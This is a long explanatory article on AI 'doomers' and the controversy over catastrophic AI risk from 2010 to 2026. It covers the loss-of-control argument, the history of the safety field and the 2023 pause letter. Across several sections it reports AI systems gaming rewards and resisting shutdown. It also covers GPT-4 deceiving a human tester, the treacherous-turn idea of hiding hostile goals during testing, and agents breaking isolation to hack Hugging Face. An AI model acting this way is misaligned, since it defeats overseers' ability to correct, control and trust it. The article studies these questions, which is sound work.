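# Fear of catastrophe from AGI and the public controversy over AI, 2010 to 2026

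## What do "doomers" fear, and who are they?

An AI "doomer" is someone who thinks the risk of advanced artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe for all of humanity is high enough to call for drastic action. The label is often derogatory, and the people it covers agree on little beyond the danger. The fear is older than the label. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. By 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was warning that such a machine, given a badly chosen goal, might permanently destroy what people need to flourish. From the early 2010s a growing number of researchers, executives and campaigners warned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

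In September 2026 the warning reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that his employers were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions learned that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

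This fear is one part of the public controversy over AI. People also object to AI because they expect to lose their jobs, live near a planned data centre, find the software biased or intrusive, or distrust the companies that sell it. Many of them think warnings of extinction are nonsense.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Definitions differ, and forecasters who use a stricter one will expect AGI later. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Journalists often conflate the two, as Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* does, but an AI that matches a good accountant poses rather different problems from one that can outthink every government.

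An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes a future in which people survive under a power they can never overthrow. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else.

P(doom) is mock-mathematical slang for the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe from AI. Speakers differ on the outcome and the time span they mean. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by the blogger wennerberg in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would have ended normal life for his readers, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Shlegeris was estimating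 the chance of a broader and sooner outcome, so the two figures don't show which man is more pessimistic.

### The argument for loss of control

The central fear is that people will build a system more capable than themselves and then fail to control it. In outline:

1. People can build AI systems that exceed human ability, and they have strong incentives to do so.
2. High ability does not guarantee humane goals.
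3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably specify a system's goals, or check which goals it has.
5. A system with superior ability and the wrong goals could therefore take control from humanity, and keep it.

Stephen Hawking argued that such systems are possible because no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. Many doomers also point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. If that works, superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

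In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), an Oxford philosopher, called the claim about ability and goals the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, all of which a mind can have without any kindness. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, but it gives reason to doubt that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and then do it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the point to trained systems, arguing that making a system very good at reaching its goals does not by itself give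 it any concern for human welfare or any dislike of power.

Bostrom also supplied the reasoning about resources and shutdown, which he called instrumental convergence. A system whose goal lies some way in the future is more likely to reach it if it is still running at the time, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, since a version of itself with a new goal would no longer work towards the old one. Money, computers and influence help with both counting sand and making paperclips, so a system with either goal has a reason to acquire them. The argument does not require the system to feel anger or ambition, since "goal" here can mean just the result towards which it steers.

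Developers of modern AI do not write goals directly into a program. They reward behaviour that scores well and hope that the system ends up pursuing what they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a paper critical of the whole argument, collects cases in which it did not. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The reward was a poor stand-in for the real aim. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, even though its reward was sensible. These are toy systems, and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. A capable system might be harder to catch, because researchers still struggle to interpret the inner workings of large models and because a system that aimed to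 disempower people would gain nothing by telling them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the argument a more exact form, which Thorstad restates as six claims about the world by 2070. First, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and pursue goals. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Fifth, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Under the third claim, people would deploy a dangerous system because it would seem to work and would sell.

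Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. A reader who gives every claim 80% gets about a 26% chance of catastrophe, while one who gives every claim 50% gets under 2%. Ordinary disagreements about the claims can therefore lead to very different levels of alarm.

An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, illustrates each step of the argument. Someone asks a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds, which no human team could do. Its skill at biology gives it no reason to care what happens to patients. Fast trials need laboratories and many people with tumours, so it has a reason to acquire both. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching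 it off, since that would delay the cure (Russell's version leaves this step out, but it follows from Bostrom's reasoning). Nobody intends any harm, but the developers asked for speed, left out what they took for granted, and had no reliable test that would have exposed the gap. Within weeks, in Russell's telling, the system has induced multiple tumours in every living human being, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

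Critics dispute most of these steps. Thorstad, for example, agrees that power is useful for many goals but finds no good argument that AI systems would pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

### Misuse by people

"Doom" can also refer to a different danger, in which the AI does what its user wants but the user intends harm. A terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen, or a hostile state might use it to attack power grids and banks. Gulf News reports that many researchers see people who would use AI against their adversaries as the greater danger. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which judged that AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens but still envisioned humans directing any such attack. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the same distinction between systems that help people do harm and systems that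 pose risks in their own right.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Aligning an AI to its user does nothing against misuse and may make it worse, since a terrorist would want an AI that faithfully does what he intends. The defences against misuse are refusals, limits on access, and monitoring for suspicious requests. Anthropic, for instance, said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such measures do much less against a system that itself works against its developers. The proposals for that danger are to study the system's goals, confine it, or not build it.

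The same kind of weapon can figure both in fears that people will misuse AI and in fears that they will lose control of it. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which wennerberg quotes, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. A bioterrorist might use the same means, but here no human gives the order. On a far smaller scale, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, in July 2026. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the company had meant to keep the agents isolated and had not foreseen how they would coordinate. This cyberattack belongs with the fear about control, although the agents were far from unstoppable.

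### How "doomer" became a label

The playwright Robert Greene used the word "doomer" in the late sixteenth century for a goddess who dealt out ill fates. Merriam-Webster records two senses, an early one of a person who pronounces a legal sentence and another of a person who foretells bad outcomes. The modern usage developed on the internet, and by 2008 the word was current on forums whose members expected oil to run out and society to collapse. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the "doomer" as a cartoon of a young man in a dark beanie who had given up, one of several mocking characters whose names were based on "boomer". Writers on climate change adopted the word soon afterwards, and it spread to AI in the arguments of 2023.

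Merriam-Webster defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, naming AI and the climate as examples, and often one who believes that nothing can be done. That fatalism is a poor description of people who think AI may kill everyone, who tend to write books, lobby legislators and protest outside company offices. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, from AISafety.info, a group of volunteers and specialists who want to reduce the risk, distinguishes three beliefs: that extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices, that it is highly probable, and that it is inevitable. It describes the third as uncommon. Many AI researchers and heads of laboratories hold the first.

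Most uses of "doomer" are unfriendly. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses newspapers of spreading doomerism and calls the result an out-of-control panic. TechTarget found the word more common as a pejorative than as a self-description, and one of its interviewees had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Some do, though, and sympathetic writers have adopted the word because they have nothing shorter. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a piece he introduces in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, uses it neutrally for researchers and policy experts who believe, in his words, that AI "could get so good it could be bad".

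By 2026 the insult "doomer" had spread to people whose main complaint was about data centres. Townhall's opinion column *Democratic Socialism Doomerism* (2026) applies it to the Democratic Socialists of America for their campaign against data centres. The label had some basis, since Brad Lander, a candidate for the US House in New York, had warned of a "non-negligible chance" of human extinction unless the country adopted protections and a moratorium on data centres.

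### The camps

Doomers, in the narrowest sense, are people who want to halt AI development. Singal calls Eliezer Yudkowsky the godfather of the camp. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason with less bias. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a milder demand for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traces the coalition to the rationalists and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. He also accuses the coalition of having sped up AI development.

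Some of the people who warn about AI also build it, at the frontier laboratories that train the most capable models. Two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, appear in Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc*, which the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) describes in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*. Roher asks Altman to promise that things will go well, and Altman replies that he cannot. Amodei compares AI to a train that will run over anyone who stands in its way. The builders' defense is roughly that if AI cannot be stopped, a cautious company does more good by helping to build it than by staying out. In September 2026 Amodei nonetheless called for the industry to slow its pace.

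Critics concerned with present harms often fiercely oppose both the AI companies and the doomers. Present harms are damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, surveillance, misinformation and job loss. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom yomoyomo cites, compares a runaway model to a collapsed bridge, where people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to fall. She can therefore take the Hugging Face attack seriously as a matter of the builder's liability. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises both boosters and doomers for proclaiming the technology's awesome power. Extinction activists and data-centre protesters also have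 little to do with each other, and when wennerberg asked why at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the split is a mistake, at least among researchers, and want a single field that judges all work on AI harms by its merits.

A calmer camp regards AI as an ordinary technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued this in 2025, expect AI to matter greatly but to spread over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. Schneier on Security (2023) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's similar view that the dangers will not be sudden and people will see them coming.

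Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, became prominent in 2023. It treats delay itself as harmful because people suffer every year that they go without better medicine or faster growth. Roher's film features a leading e/acc advocate who goes by Beff Jezos, and yomoyomo notes that the optimists cheered the director up after the safety researchers had frightened him.

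These camps differ over policy at least as much as over probability, and "doomer" blurs the two. Hubinger, whose figure is above 10%, led alignment work at a company that trains frontier models. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has given a figure of 10%, takes this as a reason for "proceeding with due caution" rather than abandoning AI. Yudkowsky wants the work to stop. A person can also favour a ban at a fairly low probability because everyone alive could die, or oppose one at a high probability because they think it would fail and leave AI development to less careful builders. Rob Bensinger has proposed separate terms for the two questions, with "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of around 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80%, and other words for views on whether and when to build AGI. According to AISafety.info, no alternative to "doomer" has caught on.

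## How did the worry leave a small circle between 2010 and 2022?

The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines, once built, would soon surpass human abilities and that people should then expect them to take control. According to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), a sceptical article, he called the prospect "remote" and expected such machines, if they came at all, within the next millennium. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing, gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the process of machines designing ever better machines, which at the time he mostly hoped would happen. In April 2000 Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The article (Joy, 2000) warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves and escape control, and it asked researchers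 to give up the most dangerous work. It got "a lot of buzz", wrote Karin (2000), who directed an American computing centre. Joy complained that people who knew about the dangers kept telling him his worries were nothing new.

### The small circle

At most a few dozen people worked on the danger full-time around 2010. Several of them knew one another from the Extropians mailing list, which enthusiasts of radical technology had started in 1991. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute took up that problem instead. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum whose members discussed human error, probability and AI.

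Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, posted there as lukeprog. His *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) gives a timeline of the idea that AI could be catastrophic. It includes Samuel Butler's 1863 call to destroy every machine, Good's 1970 proposal for an association to study superintelligence, and a 1977 novel in which a program fakes its own death while secretly gathering strength. One reader doubted that the post had been worth the time. Muehlhauser replied that the history might cure people of hero worship, but he admitted that he had found no good idea in the old literature that he hadn't already met elsewhere. Much of the argument was decades old, but it had few advocates whom an outsider had some reason to trust.

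Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. He liked to point out how few other researchers studied the institute's subject. In 2013 he reported that an academic database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn had told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. The centre would study AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

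Price argued that if the risks were real, their resemblance to science fiction added to the danger by discouraging serious people from investigating them. Cambridge's name, he said, could give them "academic respectability". He also argued that machines could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas are dying out because humans control their surroundings, he said, and human hostility has little to do with it. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, still opened her news report by asking whether computers could take over the world or whether that was just science fiction, but she could now report that philosophers and scientists at Cambridge thought the question deserved study.

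### From Russell to Musk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, including on a panel at a major AI conference. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because many of his colleagues had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. He also put the argument in terms they used. He wrote in 2014 that a program that optimises an objective will often set variables the objective leaves out to extreme values. A car programmed only to minimise journey time, for example, could run red lights and make its passengers sick. Engineers had seen milder versions of this problem for years. Even so, some specialists in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, rejected Russell's view because they associated him with older, logic-based AI. Their own method had been sweeping the field since 2012, and they were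 reluctant to hear that its success might be bad news.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat took the subject to general readers in October 2013 with *Our Final Invention*. In an excerpt from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he points out that people who quote Good's famous paragraph usually omit its proviso. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also leaves out the proviso. Barrat also obtained a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 and never read aloud. Good's 1965 paper began by saying that the survival of man depended on the early construction of such a machine. In the note, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition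 would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. The psychologist Gary Marcus, reviewing the book for the New Yorker, objected that no existing AI had the drives Barrat feared, but he thought Barrat was right to ask about the danger.

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking signed an article with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, had just come out, and the four complained that it would be easy to dismiss the subject as fiction. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Members of LessWrong already knew these arguments, but Hawking, probably the most famous scientist alive, brought them to people who had never heard of the forum. Critics could easily reply that three of the four authors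 were physicists.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July. LessWrong members had awaited it for so long that lukeprog posted a 75% confidence interval for its publication date, and later had to widen it. Published by Oxford University Press, it was the first thorough academic treatment of the fear. Besides the claims about goals and power described earlier, Bostrom dwelt on speed and deception. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months, nobody would have time to correct mistakes. Good behaviour during testing might also prove little, because a system too weak to win a conflict with its makers has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough, whatever its goal. Friendly and hostile systems could therefore pass the same tests. Bostrom called the moment when a hostile system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

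Bostrom then sorted the possible defences into limits on what a system can do and choices about what it wants. One such limit is confinement, such as keeping the system on a computer with no internet connection. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement would fail, suggesting that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards will eventually give them helpful advice that also sets him free. Bostrom agreed that limits could work only temporarily. The system would still need the right goals, and he had no solution for how to provide them. Many AI researchers dismissed the book as philosophy. They had some reason to, since Bostrom wrote little about the neural networks they were building, but this omission doesn't refute his argument about testing.

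Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book to his followers in August 2014. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with AI, we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. Musk added nothing to Bostrom's argument, but he had an enormous audience, a reputation for building things, and a phrase that fitted in a headline. He also called for regulators to watch the field, more loudly than most of the philosophers had. The phrase also helped sceptics, who could now criticise the demon comparison without addressing Bostrom's argument.

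### Puerto Rico and the first backlash

Musk and Hawking had reached the public, but Tegmark, Tallinn and several colleagues wanted to reach AI researchers, and in 2014 they set up the Future of Life Institute in Boston. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for academics and people from the industry. The Cambridge centre helped organise it, and no journalists attended. The participants produced an open letter that asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A longer accompanying document covered unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software security, as well as the control of superintelligence. Musk paid for a first round of research grants.

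Thousands of people signed the letter, including many leaders of the field. It did not mention extinction, and its central demand was that AI systems should do what people want. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, signed it and later became one of the doomers' fiercest opponents. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many experts feared for humanity, but they do show that by 2015 AI researchers could publicly call for safety research without embarrassment.

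The attention irritated many in the profession. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. *Mocking AI Panic* argued that pundits overstated how far AI had come since Turing's day. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. That autumn Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, wrote that most experts saw no threat from superintelligence. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a reply saying that some experts were worried.

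Two reports in 2016 supported the sceptics. In September, a panel of academics convened by Stanford University found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". A month later, a White House report discussed superintelligent AI and advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Neither report quite contradicted the doomers, whose claim was mostly about later decades. Still, the White House had considered the question, which would have been hard to imagine in 2010.

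People who studied the effects of software already in use had a different complaint. In June 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that hand-wringing over superintelligence distracted from discrimination by existing systems. She suspected that the warnings appealed to affluent white men because they had little else to fear from the technology. Unlike Ng, who thought the worry was premature, Crawford thought it did harm by crowding out a more urgent one, and their objections drew on very different politics.

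### The worry as engineering

Also in June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The first author was Dario Amodei, then at Google and later the head of Anthropic. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot, and they described five ways in which it could go wrong:

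- It knocks over a vase because going straight through is quicker, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by shutting off its own camera.
- It can't ask its owner about every object, so it has to work out from little feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone.
- It experiments with new ways to mop, and tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
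- It learned to clean in offices, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

The camera trick is the same kind of failure as the bucket that hid the unwatered tomatoes, and a graduate student could test a fix for it on a small simulated robot within a few months. Amodei and his colleagues mentioned superintelligence briefly and said that such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

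Researchers did the same for the problem of shutdown. In 1970, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good had doubted that people could just cut the power to a superintelligent machine, because it might recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and then replace them with robots. Later in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned the question into a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human knows U and permits the action only when U is above zero, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value once the human has vetoed the bad cases. That is at least as much as the better of the other two options, which is worth max(E[U], 0).

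Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain what the human wants, and it weakens if the human makes mistakes. The result doesn't fully solve the problem, but it turned Good's worry into a question researchers could make progress on.

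"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) changed the argument more than any other step in these years. Several of the people raising the worry now worked at the companies building AI, and they reached a new audience among machine-learning students. Safety workshops appeared at the main conferences, and people who worked on the subject were mocked less and politely ignored more. But under the new framing, a researcher could spend years on cleaning robots without believing in any catastrophe, and success with weak systems might not carry over to one that understood its tests better than its testers did.

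### Asilomar, and Musk against Zuckerberg

The Future of Life Institute gathered researchers again in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most concerned matters such as privacy, transparency and shared benefits, but some went much further than the letter of 2015. One called for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, and another for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so someone who thought the probability negligible could endorse this principle and do nothing. Still, heads of leading laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a document that named existential risks, as did LeCun.

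In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. He urged them to regulate it before anything went wrong, arguing that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered a question about this during a broadcast. He called doomsday scenarios negative and "pretty irresponsible", and said AI could save lives through better diagnosis and safer cars. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

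Neither man offered much of an argument. But most of the people arguing about this in 2015 had been professors, and now two of the richest men in the industry were disagreeing in public about whether the government should intervene. Accelerationists would repeat Zuckerberg's claim that delay leads to deaths in 2023.

### The quieter years, 2018 to 2022

Press interest in extinction then fell, for several likely reasons. The warning had depended heavily on two celebrities. Hawking died in March 2018, and Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, left its board that year and gave more of his attention to his other companies. Nothing had happened that looked like the start of a takeover. Reporters also had documented cases of AI harming people to write about. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis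 programs got the sex of dark-skinned women wrong in up to 35% of cases, against under 1% for light-skinned men. From 2020 there was a pandemic to cover. The researchers' own change of tone probably contributed too, because an example such as a robot breaking a vase was less newsworthy than earlier talk of a demon. Nobody has established how much each of these reasons mattered.

The research community kept growing. Russell had opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016, and both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams. Cambridge's centre had held more than 35 expert workshops by about 2020, according to *Existential Risk*, the university's account of the centre's influence for a national research assessment. Its staff had also helped to create a parliamentary group on future generations. In 2018 they worked with the Oxford institute and others on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report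 on how criminals, propagandists and hostile states might exploit AI. A House of Lords select committee cited the report, which dealt with misuse by people, a subject governments found much easier to discuss than machines that seize control.

Cambridge says OpenAI followed that report's recommendation to assess risks before publishing when, in February 2019, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. The university had every incentive to claim influence in such a document, and OpenAI employees had co-written the report, so the idea may have travelled in both directions. Some researchers accused the company of hype and of keeping its work from academics. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could then point out that the danger had not materialised,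 while the company's defenders could argue that the delay had done little harm.

Specialists continued to argue about loss of control. When LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI would have no urge to dominate because it had not evolved one, Russell answered on Facebook with the example of a robot that only wants to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off, and it has a button that disables that person, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. They agreed about the toy robot but still disagreed about whether designers would foresee enough of the safeguards that a far more capable system needed, which a simulation of the toy case could not settle.

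Books by Russell (*Human Compatible*, 2019) and Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020) restated the case for general readers without causing an uproar. Inside the field, advances in the technology changed minds. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write essays and simple programs without being specifically trained to, and some researchers began to expect AGI much sooner. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its declared purpose. Yudkowsky drew the gloomiest conclusion, writing on LessWrong on April Fools' Day 2022 that humanity was going to fail to solve the problem and should try to die with dignity. Despite the date, he meant most of it. That June, a story about dangerous-sounding AI did reach the wider public, but it was about a Google engineer who believed that his company's chatbot had feelings.

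### The end of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years and not long after its subject had gained wide attention. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits it with the concept of existential risk.

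Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blamed the institute's closure on "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy. Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, and complained of pressure to conform on a team whose members were mostly not philosophers. Both accounts come from the institute's side of the dispute. Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, calls his report an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Bostrom had also apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, though the hiring freeze was more than two years old by then. He left Oxford when the institute closed, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. By that time AI companies and the British government employed far more people on the safety of advanced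 AI than his institute ever had.

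## Why did the warnings of 2023 divide the AI world?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 with a simple chat interface. Specialists had seen most of its abilities before, but now anyone with a browser could try them, and by one estimate 100 million people did so within two months. Google rushed to release a rival. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. During a long conversation with a New York Times reporter, the chatbot generated messages that professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

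GPT-4 followed on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top tenth of candidates, though a later analysis put the score lower, and some Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in it. Before the release, outside testers checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found that it couldn't. But in one test it deceived a human worker whose help it needed with one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle.

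Many researchers who had expected AGI late in the century, if at all, began to revise their forecasts, but they disagreed about how to respond.

### The call for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed a public and verifiable pause covering all the main developers, with a government moratorium if the companies refused. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

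The letter warned that AI might flood the world with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, produce minds that replace humans, or escape control. People with quite different worries could therefore sign it, which helped to attract names but makes the total of 31,810 signatures hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter named Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari first. Musk and Russell also signed. Some of the names listed were fake or had been added without the person's agreement. An early version of the list included LeCun, who said he had never signed.

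Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent deep learning, gave the letter a credibility among researchers that Musk could not. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Fortune (2023) got no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google on the day the press began covering the letter. Altman later complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

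The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) pointed out that the proposed pause would affect neither most research nor products already on the market, although opponents often described it as a halt to AI research. A more serious objection was that six months might achieve little. Chip makers would keep producing chips, so the laboratories could make a larger jump when they resumed, and nobody had a way to check compliance in China. LeCun mocked the idea by imagining the Catholic Church in 1440 asking for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. Critics of AI's present harms complained that the signatories dwelt on hypothetical minds when companies were already hurting people.

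No laboratory paused. Musk had incorporated his own AI company that March. Six months later Tegmark, the institute's president, said executives had told him privately that they wanted to slow down but could not do so alone. If they were sincere, a voluntary pause was the wrong approach, because each company would stop only if its rivals did. Tegmark still thought the letter had worked better than he expected, because people could now discuss the danger without embarrassment.

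Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In an article for Time on 29 March he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He asked governments to shut down all large clusters of specialised chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. Business Insider reported his demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" ban with no exception for armies, and noted that Bloomberg had already called him an "AI Doomer" that month.

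Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike", and this clause overshadowed the rest. Critics accused him of calling for violence, and some accused him of calling for nuclear war. He replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty with conventional weapons as a last resort, not a nuclear first strike. But he had also written that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Anyone who accepts his prediction can follow the reasoning, since a war that leaves survivors is better than the death of everyone, but those who doubted it thought he was proposing to risk millions of lives on the strength of an argument. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction the next day, people in the room laughed.

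### Hinton leaves Google

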